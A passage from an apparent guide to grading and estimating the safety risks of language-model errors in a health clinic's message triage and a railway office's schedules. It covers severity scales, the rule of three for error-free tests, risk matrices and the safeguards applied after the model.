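The routine patient's row covers only the person who made the trip. If her visit delays treatment for someone with a heart attack, that delay is a separate hazard, and its worst outcome is death.

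One death is "major" on the clinical scale, the second-highest level, but "catastrophic" on the military scale, the highest. Copying a grade from one sector to another can therefore be dangerous. A contractor might match the levels by rank and enter the hazard as "critical", the second-highest military category. In the Department of Defense's risk matrix, a catastrophic hazard with a "remote" likelihood (unlikely but possible) is a serious risk, and a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts it. A critical hazard with the same likelihood is a medium risk, which doesn't require that agreement.

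The same word can mislead because severity scales define it differently. "Critical" means at least one death in the European guide but a permanent partial disability in the American standard. A hazard that threatens a crew of six, like the crew at Margam, could be rated "critical" on one railway scale and "catastrophic" on the other two.

Grades for the same harm can also differ within one sector. Guidance from Britain's National Patient Safety Agency (2001) graded a single patient's death "catastrophic". *Grading Scale According to Actual Harm*, from DCHS, a community health trust in Derbyshire, has "death or major injury / illness" as its top grade. The five-level NHS scale places one death one level below the top.

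Labels for risk vary in the same way. One U.S. Air Force test complex merges the military standard's "medium" and "low" risks into a single "low" level. A very improbable hazard that could kill someone is therefore a medium risk under the standard but a low risk at the complex. European railway companies can also differ. According to the contents list in Standards.ie's *EN 50126-1:2017* (2017), the general railway standard covers the calibration of risk matrices only in an informative annex, which gives guidance, not requirements.

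A team should record the name of the scale and the outcome next to every grade, for example "major on the NHS scale: one patient dies". It should also record the version, because the scale may be revised. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), a safety standard for makers of health software, is still active, but a consultation on improving it closed on 11 September 2026.

### Grade the hazard, not the wording error

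Wrong locations in the railway office's output records can differ greatly in severity. In one record, the model writes "platform 2" instead of "platform 3" on a night when both adjoining lines are closed. In another, it names the wrong tunnel. If the team gives all location errors the same grade, it will either spend time on the platform error or neglect the tunnel error. The hazard "a crew is in a tunnel that is open to trains" has a clear grade, whatever its cause.

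The size of an error in a text is not a reliable guide to how severe the hazard is. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared hospital records written by physicians with records written by language models. Some of the physicians' records had milligrams in place of grams, or the reverse. This one-letter mistake changes a dose a thousandfold, and the patient could die if a nurse gives the drug as recorded.

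Asgari and colleagues use "major" in two ways. They call an error major if it could change diagnosis or treatment, but they call a harm major if, for example, one patient dies. A major error might only lead to a different skin cream being prescribed, so the number of major errors doesn't show how many could be fatal.

Testers still have to label errors, because errors are what they can count. They can note the hazard each error could cause and give the error that hazard's grade. If an error fits no hazard on the list, either it is harmless or the list is missing a hazard.

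### Grade the worst credible outcome, not the average

The European Union Agency for Railways tells analysts to choose a class by the most credible unsafe consequence of a failure. They can ignore implausible scenarios, but they must still consider outcomes that are worse than usual. For example, the agency treats a derailment as potentially killing several people, even though not every derailment is catastrophic.

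Even if most emergency patients in the routine queue survive, their survival rate concerns likelihood, not severity. If the clinic's team averaged the outcomes, it might write "a longer stay in hospital", and the worksheet would omit the deaths.

Zhu and colleagues' results show how this can happen with real records. They used the files of 256 patients admitted to a hospital in Hubei, China, with acute poisoning. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1 each used the earlier notes to write the record of a senior physician's first ward round, which sets out the diagnosis and treatment plan for the rest of the stay. Three senior emergency physicians compared the models' records with the physicians' originals without knowing who or what had written each one.

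Quality was scored out of 25 and potential harm from 0 to 7, where 1 means distress or brief discomfort, 4 means permanent harm and 7 means death.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality score | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |
| Mean number of errors per record | 2.56 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Mean potential harm | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Records with a harm score of 4 or more | 8 (3.1%) | 5 (2.0%) | 2 (0.8%) |

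About one DeepSeek record in 32 could have led to permanent harm or worse, although all three averages for harm are below 1, which suggests that a typical record could cause a little distress at most. The average barely changes with the severity of these eight records. Raising all of their scores from 4 to 7 would increase it by only 0.09. DeepSeek also had the best quality score and the most high-harm records, so a hospital that chose a model by average quality would not have seen the problem.

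The high-harm errors included a lower level of nursing care for critically ill patients and the omission of important findings from the physical examination. Most of the models' errors were omissions. All three groups had roughly one fabrication for every four records.

The study is much weaker as a comparison between models and physicians. Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in the number of high-harm records (P = .02) but not in mean harm (P = .38). The figures in their tables imply the reverse. If all three sources were equally risky, differences as large as those between 8, 5 and 2 high-harm records would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The differences in mean harm are far too large to be due to chance. The researchers also did not link the records to patient outcomes, so the harm scores are judgements about what could have happened.

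Averaging graders' scores can hide severe cases too. Zhu and colleagues averaged the three raters' scores in their analysis of quality. If they also averaged the harm scores, a record with scores of 7, 2 and 2 would have had a mean of 3.7 and been left out of the high-harm group, although one physician thought it could be fatal.

The word "credible" keeps the team from grading hazards too severely. A patient with a routine problem could die in a car crash on her way to the emergency department, and the team could imagine a death resulting from almost any hazard. If it counted such deaths, almost every hazard would get the top grade and the scale would not distinguish between them. Even when the team applies the rule well, several hazards can share the top grade. On the military scale, three of the four hazards in the earlier table do, so the team can separate those three only by likelihood.

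Some scales for incident reports, such as the one from DCHS, grade the harm that occurred. The near miss at Bookham Tunnel would rank low on such a scale because the train hit nobody. The National Patient Safety Agency's grades covered potential as well as actual harm, and the agency advised that the depth of an investigation should depend on the grade, even for a near miss. A hazard analysis needs a scale that covers potential harm because it takes place before anyone has been harmed.

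### Grade before counting safeguards

Suppose a nurse at the clinic reads the whole routine queue every two hours. Because of this check, the team decides that an emergency patient in that queue would come to little harm, and it grades the hazard "minor". Months later, a manager who needs the nurse elsewhere looks up the hazard's entry, sees the low grade and stops the check. The manager can't tell from the entry that the grade is correct only while the check continues.

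The Department of Defense avoids this by having analysts record an initial risk for each hazard and keep it as a fixed baseline. Asgari and colleagues' doctors likewise judged what an error could do if nobody corrected it. In the European railway guide, the two classes apply directly only if no effective barrier outside the failed system could prevent the accident. If there is such a barrier, analysts can account for it in a separate step.

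Breaking the rule can also make a team count the same safeguard twice. In the American matrix, a catastrophic hazard with an "occasional" likelihood is a high risk. If a reviewer catches most of the errors, the team might reasonably lower the likelihood to "remote", which makes the risk serious. If the team then lowers the severity to "critical" because of the same reviewer, the risk becomes medium. The second reduction is unjustified because the reviewer makes a death less likely without changing how severe it would be.

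Some measures reduce severity. If the railway office changes a job so that only one worker is ever on the track, the worst outcome falls from several deaths to one. The hazard then moves from "catastrophic" to "major" on the five-level scale, but stays in the top category of the military scale. The team can record the new grade beside the original, along with the measure that justifies it.

It can be hard to say what counts as a safeguard. A team that ignores every favourable circumstance, including that people with severe chest pain usually seek help, will grade nearly every delay as fatal. A workable rule is to leave a protection out of the first severity grade if it depends on a person or a device acting correctly at the time. A physical fact, such as a missing stretch of rail that no train could cross, can count from the start.

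### Who should grade, and how far graders agree

Grading severity requires knowing what happens after the output record leaves the model. A nurse can judge how quickly an untreated allergic reaction becomes dangerous, and a signaller knows how fast trains pass a site. The supplier can explain how the model fails but benefits from low grades. In Asgari and colleagues' study, two of the vendor's employees scored the effect of errors on clinical safety. Independent graders might have reached the same scores, but the paper gives no figure for agreement on harm.

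The National Patient Safety Agency wanted health services to train the people who grade incidents and to audit their work from time to time. In New Zealand, the Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Hospital and specialist services Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2023* (2023) requires hospitals to include the views of patients and families in both the provisional and the final rating. After a review, hospitals can change the rating because of how the patient experienced the harm, but not because of how many lessons the review produced.

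When a clinic analyses a new workflow, no patient has yet experienced the harm it might cause, but a patient representative can still point out consequences that staff may overlook. For example, a parent who has spent a night in the emergency department unnecessarily may hesitate to report the next fever.

Zhu and colleagues report good agreement between their three raters on the quality scores (0.839, where 1 is perfect), but they give no agreement figure for harm. A study from Geneva, covered in a later section, reports agreement figures for a related kind of scoring.

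A team can measure its agreement by having each member grade the same twenty hazards alone before any discussion. The percentage of matching grades is not enough on its own, because it can be high by chance. If two people each put nine out of ten hazards in the top category at random, they will agree 82% of the time. The disagreements are more useful, because they may show that people are imagining different outcomes. When a nurse writes "major" and a doctor writes "minor", the team can ask each to describe the steps that lead to the harm. The higher grade should stand until they resolve the disagreement.

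Graders can also disagree because some scales mix harm to patients with harm to the organisation. The DCHS scale lists bad publicity and the cost of lawsuits alongside injuries. A grader who focuses on publicity may then rank an embarrassing letter above a delay in treatment that attracts no attention. The National Patient Safety Agency put effects on patients and effects on the organisation in separate columns, which makes it easier to see which kind of harm a grade reflects.

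### Harm spread over many people

The five-level scale distinguishes harm to one patient from harm to several, but with a language model it can be hard to tell which applies. A tired nurse who misreads one message endangers one patient. If a new prompt makes the model miss symptoms at the end of long messages, it may endanger a different patient every day until someone notices. Each case alone is "major", but the series could be "catastrophic".

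The team can enter "an emergency patient is waiting in the routine queue" and "emergency patients are repeatedly entering the routine queue without anyone noticing" as separate hazards. The second has different remedies, such as checking a sample of routine messages each day. If the team entered only the first, a fault that could kill ten people in a month would get the same grade as a single misfiled message.

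Small harms to many people cause the opposite problem. If a model adds 12 minutes to the wait for each of 10,000 messages a month, patients wait an extra 2,000 hours in total. On the five-level scale, this is "significant", the second-lowest level, because it inconveniences several patients. The grade would be the same for two patients, because "several" has no upper limit. A minor, slow-healing injury to one patient also gets this grade.

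The military scale covers lost time only if it leads to injury or enough financial loss, and the European railway classes start at one death. The team should therefore record the number of people affected and the total delay next to the grade. It should also ask whether the delay could be fatal for any of them. If it could, that patient's situation is a separate hazard with a much higher grade.

Severity scales also do not show whether the harm falls mainly on one group. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1's records scored 0.56 points below the physicians' for quality across all patients. The gap was 1.73 points for the 31 patients poisoned by biological toxins, such as wasp stings, and there was no clear difference for gas poisoning. The researchers compared quality by type of poisoning but did not do the same for harm, so it is unknown whether the high-harm records were concentrated in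 one group.

At the clinic, a model might recognise emergencies well in fluent messages but miss more of them when patients write in a second language. The clinic's overall figures could still look good if few patients belong to that group. The team could add a separate entry such as "emergency patients who write in a second language are waiting in the routine queue". This entry would have the same severity grade as the general one, because a missed emergency is graded the same whoever the patient is, but the team would have to estimate the likelihood for that group from its own messages.

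## Estimating how often a text error leads to harm

To estimate how often a text error leads to harm, a team has to follow the error from the text to the patient. A severity grade measures only how bad a harm would be, and the model's error rate doesn't measure how often harm occurs, because most wrong output records injure nobody.

### The formula and a worked example

For one kind of error and one hazard, the team multiplies five factors:

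harms per year = texts per year × share of texts where the error would matter × error rate on those texts × share of errors that safeguards miss × share of missed errors that cause harm

The calculation follows one path through an event tree, a diagram in which each event branches into its possible outcomes, with a probability on each branch. The table shows the calculation with invented figures for the clinic. "Urgent" here means the patient belongs in the emergency queue.

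| Factor | Value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per year | 200,000 | 200,000 messages |
| Urgent | 1% | 2,000 messages |
| Under-triaged by the model | 2% | 40 messages |
| Missed by safeguards | 25% | 10 patients |
| Seriously harmed | 10% | 1 patient |

The clinic should expect one serious harm a year. The 40 under-triaged messages are only 0.02% of all messages, so the clinic could truthfully report that 99.98% were free of this error.

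The number of messages comes from the portal's log. Nurses can estimate the share that are urgent by reading a random sample. If they find 10 urgent messages in 1,000, the true share is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Published test sets shouldn't be used for this estimate, since they often contain a much higher share of urgent messages than a portal receives.

The error rate must be measured on urgent messages, because a routine message cannot be under-triaged. The 2% in the example may be an underestimate. In the respiratory test described earlier, ChatGPT-5.5 set the urgency too low in 4 of 50 answers (8%) to high-risk cases.

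The team must also decide what counts as an error. In the Nigerian fever cases, Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on emergencies was 77% if a referral later that day counts as an error and 0% if it doesn't. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which also multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate, shows that which of two models looks worse can depend on which behaviour counts as a failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time.

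The next section covers how often safeguards miss an error. The last factor, the share of missed errors that cause harm, is usually the least certain. The clinic could follow up patients whose urgent messages waited too long, but there may be few of them, and some would have come to harm even with a prompt reply. Otherwise, clinicians have to estimate a range. If they think 2% to 30% of these patients would be seriously harmed, the result is 0.2 to 3 harms a year.

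Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the previous one. Suppose the clinic tests its nurses with obvious errors and they miss 25%. The model's real errors may be harder to spot, because both the model and a nurse can miss a symptom buried in the last line of a message. If nurses miss half of the real errors, the estimate doubles to two harms a year.

The result is also an average. If harms occur independently at a rate of one a year, about 37% of years will have none and 26% will have two or more. The chance of three consecutive years without harm is about 5%. A first year without harm is therefore weak evidence that the clinic's estimate was too high.

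### Why likelihood bands per output mislead

Many teams use named bands instead of calculating a rate. Asgari and colleagues rated the likelihood of errors in clinical notes on five levels: "very low" (below 1%), "low", "medium" (10% to 60%), "high" and "very high" (above 90%). They describe a "very low" likelihood as negligible or nearly negligible.

The clinic's error occurs in 0.02% of messages, well inside the lowest band, yet it causes one serious harm a year. Only 1% of messages are urgent, so even a model that under-triaged 99% of them would make this error on 0.99% of all messages. The error's likelihood would still be "very low", although the formula gives about 50 serious harms a year.

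Frequency bands based on errors per output can also put workflows in the wrong order. Suppose the railway office processes 4,000 access schedule entries a year, and the model writes a wrong location in 0.5% of them. If safeguards miss 5% of these 20 errors, and 5% of the missed errors lead to a death or serious injury, the office can expect one such accident every 20 years. Both this error and the clinic's are in the "very low" band. The railway office's error is 25 times as common per output, but the office can expect one-twentieth as many accidents per year.

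Asgari and colleagues designed their bands to compare versions of a prompt, using 25 notes per version. Even for this purpose, the lowest band, "very low", is hard to use. One note with an error is 4% of the sample, so a version can reach this band only if reviewers find no errors.

The Department of Defense defines each likelihood level both for a single item and for the whole fleet. A "remote" accident is unlikely but possible in the life of one item, while across the fleet it "can reasonably be expected to occur". The clinic can likewise record likelihood both per message and per year. The department's standard also requires each programme to document any numerical definitions it uses, so that later readers can tell what "remote" meant.

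### What a test without errors can prove

Suppose the model under-triages a share p of urgent messages. The chance that n independent messages produce no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication. The approximation works well when n is above 30.

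The table applies the exact formula to the clinic. The last two columns use the upper limit as the error rate and keep the other factors from the worked example.

| Urgent messages tested without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Under-triaged messages per year at that limit | Serious harms per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 226 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 | 0.5 |
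| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.05 |

A team therefore needs about 3,000 urgent messages to show that a rate is below 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the exact number as 2,995. The clinic receives 2,000 urgent messages a year, so collecting 3,000 takes 18 months.

If about 1% of messages are urgent, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 urgent ones. Even if the model makes no errors on those 30, its error rate on urgent messages could still be nearly 10%. To get 3,000 urgent messages by random sampling, the team would need to draw about 300,000 messages.

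Gabriel and colleagues report a 95% interval of 96.4% to 100% for their safety score, which was perfect on 100 emergencies. A model with a true score of 96.4% would send 3.6% of emergencies to the lowest level, or 72 patients a year in the clinic.

A test that finds errors can still show that the error rate is below a limit, but it has to be larger. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated controllers, showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The clinic's stricter target of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 urgent messages with no errors, 4,700 with one and 6,300 with two.

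The clinic also needs more cases if it wants limits on several fields at once. As Lonkar points out, separate 95% limits do not give 95% confidence that all of them hold. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the fields. With four fields, each gets 1.25%, and the clinic needs about 4,400 error-free cases for each field instead of 3,000.

Testing alone is impractical for showing that a failure is very rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it would take about three billion runs without a failure to show a rate below one in a billion. The paper instead proposes proving mathematically that a program works on most inputs and testing only the rest. A team could do this for ordinary software that calculates dates or copies fields, but nobody can currently prove that a large language model will process most patient messages correctly.

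An upper limit also doesn't show that one model is better than another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. This result is only about 1.3 times as likely if the true rate of harmful answers is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. The same test is much more informative where harm is more common, since 458 clean results are enough to shift the odds tenfold in favour of a rate of 0.5% over 1%.

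Difficult cases can reveal a difference between models more quickly. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so the safe model is nine times as likely to pass a single trial. The clinic could compare two models using messages written to mention the dangerous symptom only in the last line. But it could not use the resulting error rate in the formula, because most real messages are easier.

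### Why the limit may not hold in use

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the texts the model will receive. Kaur gives three conditions for applying a test result to real use: the test must contain enough cases, its inputs must represent those in use, and success on those inputs must extend to cases outside the test. A model might fail the last condition if it saw the test questions during training.

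Suppose half of the clinic's test messages mention the symptom only in the last line, compared with a fifth of its real urgent messages. If the model under-triages 5% of these messages and 1% of the others, the error rate is 3% in the test but would be 1.8% in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this kind of correction, which weights each class of test case by how often it occurs in practice. The correction cannot account for a class that the test leaves out, such as dictated messages.

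Errors can also cluster on one phrasing. If the team writes 300 messages and then makes ten versions of each by changing names and ages, the 3,000 cases provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones would. *GYROval* (2026) applies a formula from survey sampling to tests of language models to estimate this loss. The design effect is 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 cases are worth about 545 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.55%.

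If a test produces no errors, the team can't estimate the correlation from it and has to assume a value or count each group of versions as one case. Gabriel and colleagues' 100 emergencies may have this problem, since a program generated them and they cover only five types of illness.

Repeated runs of the same message have the same weakness. They show whether the model's answer is stable, but they add little evidence about other messages. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that treating repeated answers as independent understates the uncertainty. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups all paraphrases and repeated answers under the original prompt. For one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the sample more than a hundredfold.

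Standard formulas can correct for some of this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which count a group of perfectly correlated results as one observation and unrelated results as separate observations. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual confidence intervals when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases. When there are no errors in a test, the most common formula gives an error rate of zero with a margin of zero, whether the test had 10 cases or 10,000.

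The limit also applies only to the version the team tested. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turned written descriptions into formal engineering models and met the required format in all 604 cases, which gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The paper restricts this figure to cases from the same mixture of four language models. If each description went to all four models, there were only 151 different descriptions, and the limit would be about 2% if results on the same description were perfectly correlated. The system also returned rejected outputs for correction, and only 51% of outputs passed without this step. If the clinic's supplier replaces the model or somebody edits the prompt, the old test likewise becomes indirect evidence.

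### Best estimates and upper limits

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that entering upper limits for several uncertain factors in the harm formula compounds the pessimism. If the upper limits for the error rate, the safeguards and the harm are each twice the best estimate, the formula gives eight harms a year instead of one. If the three estimates are independent, all three limits would be too low only about once in 8,000 such analyses.

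Too much pessimism can lead to a bad decision. The clinic might reject a new model because a small test leaves a high upper limit on its rate, and keep an old one whose measured rate is higher than the new model's probable rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) therefore recommends combining the test results with existing knowledge and using the full range of plausible values in the calculation.

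For example, the team might expect an error rate of 2% from earlier tests and weight that expectation as if it had already seen one error in 50 messages. After 300 more messages without an error, its best estimate is one in 350, or 0.29%. The weight is a judgement, and an optimistic team could choose one that makes a dangerous model look safe. The team should record the weight and show how the result changes with other reasonable choices.

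### The dispute over probabilities

Engineers disagree about whether to put a probability on software failures. Those who estimate rates from tests treat the incoming texts as a random sample. Even if a model always misreads a certain sentence, chance determines when a patient will write it, so the error has a measurable frequency for a given group of patients.

Other engineers treat software faults as systematic, meaning that the same conditions always cause the same failure and that testing gives no information about untried conditions. They decide how rigorously to develop and check the software instead of estimating how often it will fail.

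IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, follows this approach. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but assigns software one of four safety integrity levels, based on how much the system must reduce risk. Higher levels call for stricter development and testing techniques.

The Department of Defense argues that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data", because software is generally written for one application. It bases the required work on the hazard's severity and how much authority the software has. The table shows the requirements for a hazard in the department's top severity category, which includes any death.

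| Authority of the software | What it means | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The software acts with no chance for anyone to detect an error and intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
| Semi-autonomous | There is time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | The same |
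| Redundant, fault-tolerant | A person or another system must complete the command, or the software informs critical decisions, and several independent safeguards exist | The same, without analysis of the code |
| Influential | The software informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |
| No safety impact | The software neither controls anything dangerous nor provides safety information | None |

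The railway office would have to treat its model as at least semi-autonomous, even though a scheduler approves each entry and the signaller later compares it with the crew's copy. That comparison is not independent, because both copies come from the same entry. The office could consider the "redundant" category only after adding checks that don't rely on the entry.

This approach avoids false precision and directs attention to design, but it fits language models poorly in one respect. The clinic can analyse its portal's code, but the model contains no readable rule that determines which messages count as emergencies. The approach also cannot distinguish between two models in the same role, even if one under-triages 2% of urgent messages and the other 20%.

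Kaur's calculations suggest when each side has the better case. Errors that occur in a few per cent of urgent messages are frequent enough to measure, and not measuring them would be careless. Below a rate of about 0.0014%, even 100,000 error-free prompts cannot double the odds that a model has half that rate rather than the full rate, so the team needs other evidence. The boundary depends on the size of the test and on how strong the evidence must be.

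Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, propose a way to manage risk without probabilities. A conventional probabilistic analysis lists every possible adverse event, multiplies each event's yearly frequency by its consequences and adds up the results. Gutfraind and Bier argue that this is impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the events, data are scarce and attackers adapt.

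They instead draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields. Examples that would suit the clinic include:

- Fail-safe design: a message that the software cannot process goes straight to a nurse.
- Layered defence: several different kinds of check look for the same error.
- Gradual release: the old process stays available while the new model handles some of the messages.
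- Operator checkrides: an experienced colleague observes new staff before they work alone.

There is little evidence for the catalogue. In one earlier project to reduce hallucinations, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, but this does not show that the strategies reduced errors. Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping safety systems can create new kinds of failure, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They expect teams to move towards estimating frequencies as data accumulate.

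The objection to using probabilities is strongest for hazards that nobody has thought of and for instructions that an attacker plants in a message. It is weaker for under-triage, where the clinic knows what can go wrong and can count the errors. Fail-safe design helps in both cases because it protects patients even if the estimated rate is wrong.

### The risk matrix

A risk matrix combines likelihood and severity into a single level. This is the Department of Defense's version:

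| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A separate "eliminated" level applies only when the hazard no longer exists. Under the standard, training, warnings and protective equipment cannot achieve this level, so a clinic could not claim it by telling nurses to be careful.

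The matrix is quick to use and helps decide who must approve a risk, but it loses much of the information that goes into it. The result can depend on the unit used to measure likelihood. If the one harm the clinic expects each year is a death, the rate is five deaths per million messages. For a single message, that might count as "remote", which makes the risk serious. Over ten years, the clinic would expect ten deaths, which is at least "occasional" by the fleet description ("will occur several times"), so the risk is high.

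Splitting a hazard can lower its grade. If the team replaces "an emergency patient is waiting in the routine queue" with ten entries for different symptoms, each might lead to one death in ten years. A grader could reasonably call each one "remote", and the matrix would then show ten "serious" risks instead of one "high" risk. The patients would be no safer, but the matrix has no way to add the ten entries together.

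A risk matrix can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the railway office has one hazard that could kill a single worker and is just frequent enough to count as "occasional", and another that could kill a crew of six but is slightly too rare to count as "occasional". Because the matrix classes any death as "catastrophic", it rates the first hazard as high and the second as serious, although the office would expect almost six times as many deaths from the second.

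A cell also doesn't show how good the evidence is. A team could place a hazard in the same row after 25 messages without an error or after 3,000, although the upper limits on the error rate differ by a factor of more than 100. Some methods replace the words with scores and multiply them, which causes further problems that a later section covers. If the clinic uses a matrix, it should record the estimated harms per year, the range around that estimate and the size of the test next to each cell.

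## Safeguards after the model and how often they miss an error

The clinic's estimate of one serious harm a year is based on its safeguards missing 25% of under-triaged messages. That figure is invented, and a real clinic's safeguards could easily miss more. In a small study described below, clinicians who reviewed summaries overlooked about half of the omissions.

The table lists six safeguards from the strongest, which limit the damage an error can do, to the weakest, which depend on somebody noticing the error.

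| Safeguard | Clinic | Railway office | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the task away from the model | The portal asks every patient about chest pain, and a "yes" goes straight to a nurse | The planner picks the line, place and times from lists | Wrong answers and wrong choices by people |
| Restrict what the model may decide | The model may move a message up the queue but never down | The model may draft a new entry but not change an approved one | Emergencies that the model fails to move up, and wrong drafts |
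| Check the record by fixed rules | A message containing "can't breathe" cannot be routine | The software rejects a place that is not on the named line | Anything the rules do not cover |
| Compare the record with an independent source | A nurse rates the message without seeing the model's rating | The software compares the entry with the maintenance plan behind the request | Errors that both sources contain |
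| Have a second model check the record | Another model looks for symptoms missing from the summary | Another model compares the entry with the request | Texts that mislead both models |
| Have a person review the record | A nurse compares the record with the message | The scheduler compares the entry with the request | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

The order is a rule of thumb. A careful nurse can do better than a badly written rule.

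### Taking the task away

A hospital group in Taiwan removed a model from one task after first adding two weaker safeguards. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how three hospitals used Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft the document nurses leave for the next shift. The prompt instructed the model to extract the past eight hours of vital signs, including temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and put them in order. During testing, the model sometimes supplied an average body temperature that nobody had recorded.

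An invented average can hide the most important reading. If a patient's temperature was 36.8, 36.9 and then 39.4 °C, the mean is an unremarkable 37.7 °C.

The team rewrote the prompts to forbid new values and required a nurse to check and confirm every document. The team still judged the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so the software now displays the recorded vital signs directly. The paper gives no error rate, but the decision is easy to justify without one because the readings were already in a database and ordinary software can copy them without adding false values.

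The same argument applies to blood glucose and laboratory values, which also came from databases, but Chen and colleagues report the change only for vital signs. They considered the model more reliable at summarising radiology and examination reports but did not formally measure this. The radiology summaries discussed earlier often left out the words for location and severity, which is a reason for caution.

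In the railway office, the planner could pick the tunnel from a list, so the model could no longer confuse it with the tunnel where the team collects its tools. The planner could still pick the wrong tunnel, as the error at Bookham Tunnel shows. Removing the model eliminates one cause of the hazard, but the team has to check that the replacement does not introduce a more frequent cause.

The clinic can't replace free text completely, because patients need to describe problems that no form anticipates. But it can ask patients directly about the things that would be most dangerous to get wrong, instead of relying on the model for those answers.

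### Restricting what the model may decide

Suppose nurses at the clinic read all messages in order of arrival, within four hours, and the model may only move a message forward. If the model misses an emergency, the patient waits about as long as without a model, plus the time nurses spend on messages moved ahead of theirs. In the original design, the patient could wait two working days after the same error. The restriction doesn't change the model's error rate, but it reduces the share of errors that cause harm.

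This requires staff time at the clinic, since somebody must read every message within four hours. SCPMG, a medical group in Southern California, made a similar trade-off when it set its message triage to accept more false alarms for urgent messages. According to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, the design scored lower on conventional measures but prioritized timely intervention. The group also had a central team of clinicians to handle the messages.

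*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies that combine language models with explicit rules or structured medical knowledge. It reports that one system reduced emergency misclassification to 1 in 1,020 messages through "scope restriction". The figure comes from a 2025 study of patient-portal messages by S. Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied discharge summaries. Scope restriction here means that GPT-4o could use only content retrieved from a store of triage protocols, not that the system limited which decisions the model could make.

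The 1,020 also appears to count all the messages, not just the emergencies. The review doesn't say how many were emergencies, or whether the one error was a missed emergency or a false alarm. One missed emergency would be a miss rate of about 10% if 1% of the messages were emergencies, as in the clinic, or 0.2% if half were. The system's overall F1 score was 0.88, compared with 0.27 for a prompt alone, so it was a large improvement but made many other triage errors.

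A more relevant result, which covers only life-threatening cases, is less reassuring. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* tested a system that also retrieves structured medical knowledge. The system handled 12 of 14 life-threatening cases correctly. It missed a swollen, hot, painful leg, which suggests a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. With only 14 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 96%.

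### Checking by fixed rules

Rules are most reliable for format. In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had three small models edit 70 hospital admission notes three times each. When the software enforced a schema, every model produced 70 valid records in every run. When the schema was only in the prompt, 74% to 79% of the weakest model's records were valid at the first attempt. Even with enforcement, the models differed in how well they preserved the numbers in the notes.

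The team measured this with software that compared the numbers in each note with those in the edited version, and tracked expressions of doubt in a similar way. The team used these measures to screen models, and no clinician judged whether the notes were correct. The clinic could use the same measures to check individual records. If a patient writes "39.5" and "maybe" and the summary contains neither, the software can hold the record for a nurse. The check would miss a number that the model kept but attached to the wrong person.

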